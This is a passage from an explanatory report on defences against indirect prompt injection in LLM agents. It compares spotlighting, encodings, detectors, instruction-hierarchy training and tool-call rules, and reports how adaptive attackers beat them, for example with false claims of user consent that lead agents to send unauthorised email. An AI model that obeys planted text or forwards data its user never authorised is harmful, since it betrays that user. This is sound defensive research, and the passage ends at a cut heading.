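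Suo built one version by giving instructions to GPT-4 and another by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a smaller model. Neither produced the working command for any unsigned request in the test, including requests in several languages and ones that only hinted at deletion. GPT-4 carried out all of the user's signed commands. The smaller model carried out 87% of the direct ones and 73% of those in other languages, which Suo attributes to limited fine-tuning.

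The attackers in this test only asked for a deletion, and none tried to learn the word or persuade the model to treat a plain request as a signed one. The method also lacks the main property of a signature, which is that it depends on the message. The same nonsense word authorises the deletion of any file, so anyone who learns it can use it until the user changes it. Suo accepts that the protection lasts only until the word leaks. The model has to recognise the word, so it could also leak it.

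### Marking the untrusted text

Operators can also mark the text that the model should not obey. Researchers at Microsoft described three ways of doing this, which they called spotlighting. In each, the operator's instructions describe the mark and tell the model never to follow instructions inside the marked text.

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol throughout the document, for instance in place of every space.
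- Encoding rewrites the whole document, for instance in Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 printable characters.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested delimiters, datamarking and Base64 encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with one keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed that instruction in about 60% of cases with no defence, and in nearly as many when the only defence was a warning in the operator's instructions. Delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1% for summarising and 8.0% for answering questions about the document. Base64 lowered it to 0% and 1.8% on the same two tasks.

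Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. A marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N* has *N*^*k* possible values, so five characters from a set of 50 give 312.5 million. An attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one, but doesn't need to if text inside the marks can still influence the model.

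Adaptive tests suggest that attackers can get past spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, while a search that revised its attacks against the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in the accompanying contest produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. The same types of attack worked with and without the defence, so the marks do not seem to have forced attackers to find a special technique.

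Google DeepMind got a somewhat better result, though still not a reliable defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) planted text in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.0 disclose a passport number. Three automated attack methods succeeded 65%, 82% and 82% of the time against the defended model, compared with 97–100% of the time with no defence.

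In an earlier test with email and the smaller Gemini 1.5 model, static attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time against spotlighting. On Gemini 2.0, spotlighting was only marginally successful even against static attacks. An operator who relies on markers would therefore need to test them again whenever the model changes. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the model still completes its task. In the earlier test, 68% of the model's replies to one of the attack methods were empty, and in those cases the bookkeeper wouldn't get her list, although her mail would be safe.

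### Why encoding helps, and what it costs

Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting works. Shi and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Their version inserted a special token after every eight characters, and by varying the settings they found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text. A model learns to follow instructions largely from examples in ordinary language. Splitting the words or encoding them in Base64 probably removes the familiar sequences that trigger this behaviour, but the model can still work out the content. This would explain why encoding works well against blunt commands. Shi and colleagues also expect their version to do badly against attacks in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

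The same disruption can reduce accuracy. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, regardless of where words begin and end, so the model has to decode the text while doing its task. Hines and colleagues found that GPT-4 coped well on most of their tests and GPT-3.5 did not. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reports large losses even with GPT-4 on harder tasks. GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 83.0% to 44.6%.

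One proposed defence gives the model the same material in plain text, in Base64 and in a Caesar cipher, which here moves each letter three places along the alphabet. For multiple-choice tasks, software adds up the probabilities the model gives each answer across the three versions and picks the answer with the highest total. For free text, the model combines its three replies into one in a further query. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

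| Defence | Attack success, emails | Attack success, tables | MMLU score | Maths problems in five languages | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 34.5% | 83.0% | 38.6% | 1 |
| Base64 | 3.4% | 10.4% | 44.6% | 19.1% | 1.31 |
| Caesar cipher | 2.2% | 1.7% | 63.1% | 7.3% | 1.03 |
| Mixture | 1.2% | 3.8% | 77.2% | 36.8% | 3.46 |

The mixture recovers most of the lost accuracy but costs about three and a half times as much to run as no defence. The plain copy probably accounts for much of the recovery, but it also exposes the model to the attack in its original form. Suppose an attack makes the model 95% sure of the wrong one of two answers when it reads the plain copy, while each of the two encoded copies leaves it 60% sure of the right one. The wrong answer totals 0.95 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.75 and the right one 1.25, so the mixture gives the wrong answer. With an open model,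 Qwen-2.5, the mixture let through 5.3% of the email attacks, compared with 1.5% for Base64 alone.

Zhang and colleagues used 50 fixed types of attack and did not test attackers who adapt to the encoding, which makes their choice of a Caesar cipher questionable. Hines and colleagues had warned against simple letter substitutions because an attacker who knows the rule can prepare for it.

As with encryption, the attacker's message still reaches the model. A model that can decode an invoice well enough to report the amount due can also decode a false statement about the company's rules. Encoding makes a blunt command look less like a command, but it leaves a plausible lie just as plausible. Encoding may also become less useful as models get better at reading encoded text.

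### Tags on the answers

Some defences tell the model to ignore other instructions, but an attacker can plant text that tells it to ignore the defence. In *FATH*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this conflict by letting the model answer every instruction it finds. The application creates five tags with HMAC and changes them for each query. Two tags mark the user's request and the outside text. The model puts its reasoning, its answer to the user and its answer to anything else under the other three. Software then keeps only the text under the tag for the user's answer.

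Wang and colleagues report attack success rates near 0% with GPT-3.5, even against attackers who knew the design but not the current tags. With Llama 3, the rate was 0% even against attacks that used the model's internal numbers. Both models also had a rate of 0% in simulated tool use. The method needs worked examples in the prompt, and the instructions need careful rewriting for each kind of task.

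*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test FATH, so it doesn't show whether FATH would survive such attacks, but FATH's design gives reason for doubt. The tags are hard to guess, so an attacker can't forge a complete answer in an email and have the software accept it. But a true authentication code depends on the text it authenticates, while FATH's tag is the same whatever the model writes under it. The software can check that the tag is correct, but only the model determines which answer goes under it. If the planted text leads the model to treat forwarding the mail as part of the bookkeeper's request, the model puts the forwarding under the trusted tag and the software passes it on.

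### Hidden tests

Two other defences keep a test secret from the attacker. One of them, DataSentinel, gives each piece of outside text to a separate detector model, with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector repeats the key, the software treats the text as safe. If it doesn't, the software flags the text, because the text has probably diverted the detector from its task. Its developers trained the detector to be especially sensitive to such diversions and reported that it missed almost no attacks.

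*The Attacker Moves Second* tested DataSentinel on two tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and whether it is spam. The attacker had to make the system do one task when the user had asked for the other. The attacks got past DataSentinel in every case, and the system performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker did not have to find the key. A correctly repeated key shows only that the text didn't interfere with the repetition, and the same text can still change how the main model understands its own task.

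MELON looks for the source of each tool call by running the model twice. The first run handles the bookkeeper's request as normal, and the software records every tool call. The second run replaces her request with a neutral one to summarise what the tools returned. If the model tries to forward mail in both runs, the instruction must have come from the emails, since the second request didn't mention forwarding. The method doesn't need to recognise an attack by its wording, but the second run requires more computing.

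MELON can be beaten because it catches only instructions that take effect in both runs. An automated search with no information about MELON happened to find texts that worked only in the first run, and it reached a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew MELON's design and code. Human participants produced another 69 successful attacks.

The gap between 76% and 95% shows roughly how much keeping the design secret helps, which is not much. Secrecy is also becoming harder to maintain. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes using AI coding assistants such as Claude Code to read the code of DataSentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT. The assistants found the hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. An operator can keep its own code private, but the design of a defence copied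 from a published paper is already public.

### What a proof of origin is worth

A valid signature proves which key signed the text. Like a valid tag, it doesn't show that the text is harmless, and it doesn't even show that the key's owner wrote it. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mail account, malicious invoices sent from it will pass the signature check. An honest supplier might also forward a message from a stranger, and the supplier's signature would cover the stranger's words.

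An injection doesn't require an attacker. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" injections, in which a model acts on an instruction meant for a human reader. For example, a genuine supplier might end an invoice with a request to send a copy to its new accounts office. The bookkeeper would read this as a request to consider, but her AI assistant might simply send the copy.

Proof of origin is still useful to software that can act on it. For example, the mailbox software could withdraw the assistant's permission to forward mail once the assistant opens a message from an unverified sender. This would stop the poisoned invoice from causing a leak by email, but it would also interrupt legitimate forwarding whenever a new supplier writes.

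Hines and colleagues compare the problem to one telephone companies once had. Early networks sent control tones along the same line as the caller's voice, and people learned to imitate the tones to make free calls. The companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to do this inside current language models. A permission check outside the model comes closer to a separate channel, because the permission never has to pass through the model.

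## How well do detectors and specially trained models hold up?

Detectors and specially trained models stop most attacks written in advance. They do much worse when the attacker can try an attack, see whether it worked and revise it. Attack success rates published by developers in 2026 range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the model, the task and the number of attempts.

### How developers build a detector

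Most detectors are small language models that classify text instead of writing it. One version of Meta's PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as a small chat model. Developers train the model on known attacks and harmless text until it gives high scores to the attacks and low scores to the rest. Software then blocks any text whose score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

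PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are all built this way. Google has not published the design of its own detector, Model Armor. Other tools use a full language model as a filter. DataFilter takes the user's request and a document, and returns the document without any injected instructions. PromptArmor uses an off-the-shelf model for the same task.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) split everything the agent's tools returned into sentences and deleted any that the small detectors scored above a cutoff. In the mailbox example, the assistant would receive the poisoned invoice without the suspicious sentences.

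A detector trained this way learns what known attacks have in common, which is mostly that they read like commands to an AI. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Human contestants produced another 123 successful injections under the strictest detector setting. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business content, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

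These 2025 tests covered particular versions of the defences, which the developers may have improved since. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with a separate set of attacks, which beat each of the eight defences tested more than half the time.

### False alarms

As with the résumés and web pages earlier, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If one item in 10,000 is poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones gives 90 catches and 9,999 false alarms in a million items. In general, if π is the share of items that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

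π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Raising the threshold would lower the false positive rate, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

If the software deletes flagged text automatically, nobody has to read 9,999 alarms, but the agent loses material it needs. Suppose a task depends on 50 sentences and the detector wrongly deletes 1% of harmless sentences, each independently. The chance that at least one of the 50 is deleted is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

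Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and Protect AI's detector cut the share of legitimate tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model they tried. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a strong model released in 2026, PIGuard cut the completion rate from 89.5% to 54.4%. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, two agents completed 1.7% of their tasks with Protect AI's detector, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it.

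Filters built on a full language model can interfere less with harmless tasks. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent completed 58% of harmless tasks with no defence, 54% with PromptArmor, a filter of this kind, and 35% with PIGuard.

### Training a model to rank its sources

A developer can also leave suspicious text in place and try to make the model less likely to follow it. The simplest way, prompt sandwiching, needs no training. Software repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against sandwiching, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repetition strengthens the user's request, but it doesn't help when the planted text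 is written to look like a step towards fulfilling that request.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's instructions first, then the user's, then documents and tool results. Developers write examples in which lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and train the model to answer as though the conflicting text weren't there. The model also learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict, so a user can still ask a shop's chatbot to answer in French.

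StruQ, short for "structured queries", separates the request from the data with reserved tokens. Software strips those tokens out of any outside text so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The developers then train the model on examples that have an instruction planted in the data and a correct answer that responds only to the request.

Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama, learns from pairs of replies. For each poisoned input *x*, one reply *y*⁺ answers the user and the other, *y*⁻, obeys the planted instruction. Training minimises

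−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The quantity falls as the model in training favours *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ more than the original did.

All of this training changes how likely a model is to follow planted instructions, but the model still receives trusted and untrusted text in a single stream. In the 2025 tests, adaptive attacks made StruQ produce the attacker's phrase in every case tried. Against Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Most attempts exploited the ranking by getting the model to treat planted text as a higher-ranked instruction.

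*The Attacker Moves Second* compares this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Searching for new attacks throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

Microsoft tested the instruction hierarchy in a public contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it do things the user hadn't requested, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*. Some levels combined GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained with the hierarchy, with detectors, spotlighting or several defences at once. Contestants knew the defences but couldn't see the assistant's replies. The winner, working alone, solved 36 levels. The 224 teams made 370,724 submissions,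 but Microsoft's announcement gives no overall success rate, so we know that people can beat these combinations but not how often they succeed.

### The 2026 re-tests

He and colleagues repeated the adaptive test on 61 AgentDojo cases, with 200 attempts per case and an attacker who knew the defence.

| Defence | Agent's model | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
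| PIGuard | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% |
| PromptArmor | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | Llama 3.3 | 1.6% | 24.6% |

In tests by He and colleagues, an attacker with 200 attempts still beat Meta SecAlign in about 25% of cases, compared with 96% in the 2025 test. They used their own version of the search program and a small sample of cases, so the difference doesn't show that the model had improved. They also developed a rival defence, which did better than all of these in their tests, so they had a reason to want attacks on its competitors to succeed. This makes the low figure for Meta SecAlign more credible.

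The attacker in AutoDojo has less information. It doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only how many of the users' requests each attempt worked on. A language model reviews the earlier attempts, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes another. After six rounds, the program keeps the best one. Each planted text has to work across several requests, because a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

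With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, six rounds raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, against DataFilter from 12.6% to 33.4%, and against Protect AI's detector from 7.2% to 15.4%. Without a defence, the same procedure succeeded 52.4% of the time. The detectors therefore reduced the risk, but by much less than the static results suggested.

Ma and colleagues also tried giving the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure. The attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the revised texts passed the detector more easily but had less effect on the agent. At least for PIGuard, an attacker doesn't seem to need the detector's score, which weakens one objection to the 2025 results, that a real attacker can't see it.

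The choice of model mattered as much as the detector. PIGuard let through only 4.6% of AutoDojo's attacks when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a low static success rate on that model could not be used to judge a detector added to it. Four of AutoDojo's ten defences restrict what an agent may do, and these generally held up better than the detectors.

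### Vague requests

AutoDojo's other finding concerns what the user asks for. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside material:

- Fully specified: the user names the action and all its details, such as a new address to put on file.
- Details left open: the user names the action, such as paying a bill, and the agent reads the amount and the payee from a document.
- Action left open: the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list.

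With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, static attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time on fully specified requests, 63.9% on requests that left details open and 87.5% on requests that left the action open. PIGuard reduced all three rates to zero, but AutoDojo's revised attacks succeeded against PIGuard 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% on those that left the action open.

If the user has asked the agent to do what a document says, such as complete a to-do list, an attacker who can edit the document can add an item that looks just like the genuine ones, so a detector has little to find. He and colleagues left such requests out of their tests for this reason.

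The figures for open actions rest on only four user tasks, which gave 24 test cases. On the second benchmark, which had 12 such tasks, the pattern held for software development and shopping. It did not hold for everyday errands, where attacks on an undefended agent succeeded more than 66% of the time however precise the request was. Making a request more precise still takes little effort, and the bookkeeper is safer asking for a list of this week's invoices than telling the assistant to deal with her inbox.

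### Rates in system cards

AI companies publish some attack success rates in system cards, the reports released with a model. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results of the newer benchmark, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own tests.

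| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier test | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | – | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
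| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Newer benchmark | – | 16.5% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer benchmark | – | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% | – |

The earlier Gray Swan test also covered Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and The Decoder reports rates as high as 92% for such models.

Opus 5 is clearly better than Opus 4.8, since both were tested on the same benchmark. A comparison with Opus 4.5 is less certain. The newer benchmark replaced one on which Claude models already had nearly perfect scores, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. It uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work widely, in 28 scenarios. That makes it closer to a static test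 than to the adaptive ones above, even with 15 attempts. Anthropic's own model came first, which is a reason for caution, though the involvement of two public bodies is some reassurance.

The table's two rates for GPT-5.6 Sol measure different things. The 3.77% is OpenAI's average over single attempts in its own test environments, while the 20.0% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on a different benchmark. OpenAI's 3.77% also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 2.0%, which covers 15 attempts. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's percentages don't estimate the chance of a breach in a real product. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, so its resistance to hostile users is a poor guide to how well it resists hostile documents.

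The best result comes from web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in the model's system card. If each scenario were an independent trial, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is impressive, but it applies only to the attacks that Anthropic tried.

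Automated attackers are also improving. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its other models. In a test of indirect injection against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. In the 2025 contest, people had done better than the search program. A model's low attack success rate may therefore rise as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

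### One chance in a hundred, a hundred times

By the earlier formula for independent attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 69 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100.

For Opus 4.5, this formula predicts that a 4.7% success rate in one attempt will rise to 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%. The attempts weren't independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half the scenarios have a 2% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half can't be broken. The average chance per attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios. When scenarios differ in this way and the attacker doesn't learn from failure, the formula always overestimates the risk from repetition.

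Attackers can learn from failed attempts and become more likely to succeed on later ones, so the risk from 100 attempts can't be safely calculated from a published success rate for one. System cards are more useful when they report both rates and whether the attacker could revise the attack between attempts.

### Is there an attack that no agent could recognise?

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that detectors and training both try to separate instructions from data, which is the wrong goal because an email can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Suppose someone emails an assistant to request a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if the claim is true, but the same sentence is an attack if the claim is false.

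They build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may pass. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these, such as that someone gave approval, which would make the action proper if it were true.

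The formal argument imagines two situations. In *w*⁺ the action is appropriate, and in *w*⁻ an attacker has made everything look the same. The agent sees the same evidence in both, including the results of any checks it can run. If it acts on that evidence with probability *p*, then

P(acts in *w*⁻) + P(refuses in *w*⁺) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

So at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more, and more intelligence can't help, because the evidence is identical in both cases.

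The proof is correct, but it assumes that such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown this for every deployment. If the assistant can look up the approval in the company's expense system, the evidence differs between the two situations and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. They also claim that attackers can invent more kinds of false context than any set of checks can cover, which is plausible but argued only informally.

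The theorem also gives the two errors equal weight, though one may be far more harmful. An assistant that never sends money in response to an email has *p* = 0 and can't fall for this attack, but the bookkeeper then has to handle genuine requests herself. The argument therefore supports a permanent trade-off between safety and usefulness, a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act. They measured how well PromptGuard and PromptGuard 2 told the versions apart using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. PromptGuard scored 0.43 and PromptGuard 2 scored 0.59, while guessing gives 0.5. The test was difficult because whether the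 claim is false depends on what the user has authorised, which the detectors never saw. But the small detectors described above normally see only the outside text too.

Meta SecAlign did worse than the Llama model it was built from. In cases where the user had asked only for a summary and the attack falsely claimed permission, Meta SecAlign sent an unauthorised email 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for Llama. One model also sent emails in response to most of the harmless versions, and the other in response to nearly half, so much of the failure was unrelated to the attack. In a separate test with 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but Llama warned the user about 89.8% of the injections and Meta SecAlign about 54.6%.

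In an adaptive test, an attacking model had up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorised email. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, while the original emails succeeded in 0.67%. Most of the successful emails contained false evidence of the user's consent. The same emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

In this test, the operator instructed the assistant to act on its own and not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the simplest check. The models also had no tool for confirming what the user had really said. The result is a fair warning about assistants set up this way, but it is a poor estimate of how assistants that can ask the user would perform. The test also predates Opus 5. Ready-made attacks have low success rates against that model, but those rates don't show how it would respond to false evidence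 of consent.

Clear limits from the user helped even without a detector. In another test, one email thread combined a request the user had authorised with one she hadn't. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed her approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. This fits AutoDojo's finding about vague requests.

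### What detectors are worth

*The Attacker Moves Second* acknowledges that detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most of the injections found on the open web were of that kind. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini, PIGuard cut the average success rate of four static attacks from 16.9% to 0.9%. Small detectors like it also add little delay.

A detector can also force an attacker to make more attempts. If it cuts the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 0.5%, an attacker making independent attempts needs about 138 of them for an even chance of success, instead of 34. Each failure on the victim's own system gives someone another chance to notice, but an attacker who practises on their own account leaves no trace in the victim's mailbox. The extra effort may also be small, since AutoDojo needed only six rounds and a rented language model.

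Detectors can also make an agent less useful. In tests by He and colleagues, a Gemini agent under attack completed 43% of its users' tasks with no defence but only 13% with PIGuard. An attacker who can't get the bookkeeper's mail forwarded might still stop her from getting her list. With PromptArmor, which removes the planted text and keeps more of the rest, the agent completed 52%. This kind of filter looks like the better choice for an assistant that needs to read whole documents, even though it is slower.

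The companies that sell these defences mostly present them as one layer among several. Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. Microsoft combines its detector, Prompt Shields, with spotlighting and with FIDES, which uses fixed rules to control where information from untrusted sources may go.

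## What do limits enforced outside the model achieve?

Limits enforced outside the model are useful because a malicious input will sometimes mislead the model. If an invoice containing an attacker's instructions misleads a bookkeeper's AI assistant, ordinary software can still limit what the assistant does next. This works well when the attack needs an action that the user's task doesn't, such as forwarding email when the bookkeeper asked for a list. It helps much less when the attacker can succeed using only permitted actions or false information.

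In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that an agent free to attempt any task can guarantee this, so all their designs limit the tasks an agent can attempt.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current job requires. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper on computer security. It pairs least privilege with the reference monitor, a 1972 idea for a checkpoint that examines every action, resists tampering and is small enough for people to verify.

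To list this week's invoices, the assistant only needs to search and read mail. If the software withdraws the sending and forwarding tools before the model opens a message, an instruction planted in that message can't make the model send or forward anything. But if permission covers a whole tool, as in Chan's *Encrypted Prompt*, the software can't allow forwarding to the user's accountant without also allowing forwarding to the attacker.

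### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by checking the details of each call as well as the tool's name. For example, a rule can allow forwarding only to the accountant's address. The software first applies the rules that forbid calls, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message and can carry on with the user's task.

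Nobody can write rules by hand for every possible request, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The model can propose changes later, for example when the agent learns the name of the person it should message. Updating the rules this way is vulnerable to attack because the model now sees outside text.

Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that can prove or disprove logical statements. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. The software accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

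*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that *P*′ allows nothing that *P* didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If the poisoned invoice persuades the model to add forwarding, the solver will detect the expansion, whatever reason the model gives for it.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept utility about the same. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not apply. The low rates came from software enforcing rules that the model had mostly written well. The first set of rules, without updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

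*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the update step to loosen the limits, and that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand. The approval requirement deals with the first problem only if the approver refuses bad expansions of the limits. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so the approver would not have to answer constantly.

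### An adaptive test of Progent

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested no defence like Progent, but Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent in June 2026 on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the rules. The utility figures below are for agents under the standard attack.

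| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording they aimed at the rule-writing model made the text less persuasive to the agent. They wrote one attack by hand, did not run an automated search for better versions, and did not try an attack that used only permitted actions. They call the contrast with the 90% success rates against detectors "suggestive, not conclusive".

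The averages also include the workspace tasks, where no attack worked even without a defence. If those tasks are excluded, the three attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Three runs gave similar results, but each used the same eight user tasks per group, so they are weak evidence of how Progent would do on other tasks.

Progent cut utility by more than half on the Slack tasks and by about half on the workspace tasks, where it brought no measured gain in security. Shi and colleagues saw no such loss of utility with GPT-4o. A small model may write rules that block calls the task needs, so an operator should test utility with the model that will write them.

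### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

With Progent, the same model still reads the mail and chooses the tool calls. The dual-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits these jobs between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and plans the actions, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, and the privileged model can use a label in a tool call without seeing the stored answer.

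The designer can also restrict what the quarantined model may answer. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks whether each file is an invoice and can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. This protection is strong, but it suits only tasks that the designer can break into such narrow questions.

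### The mailbox example in CaMeL

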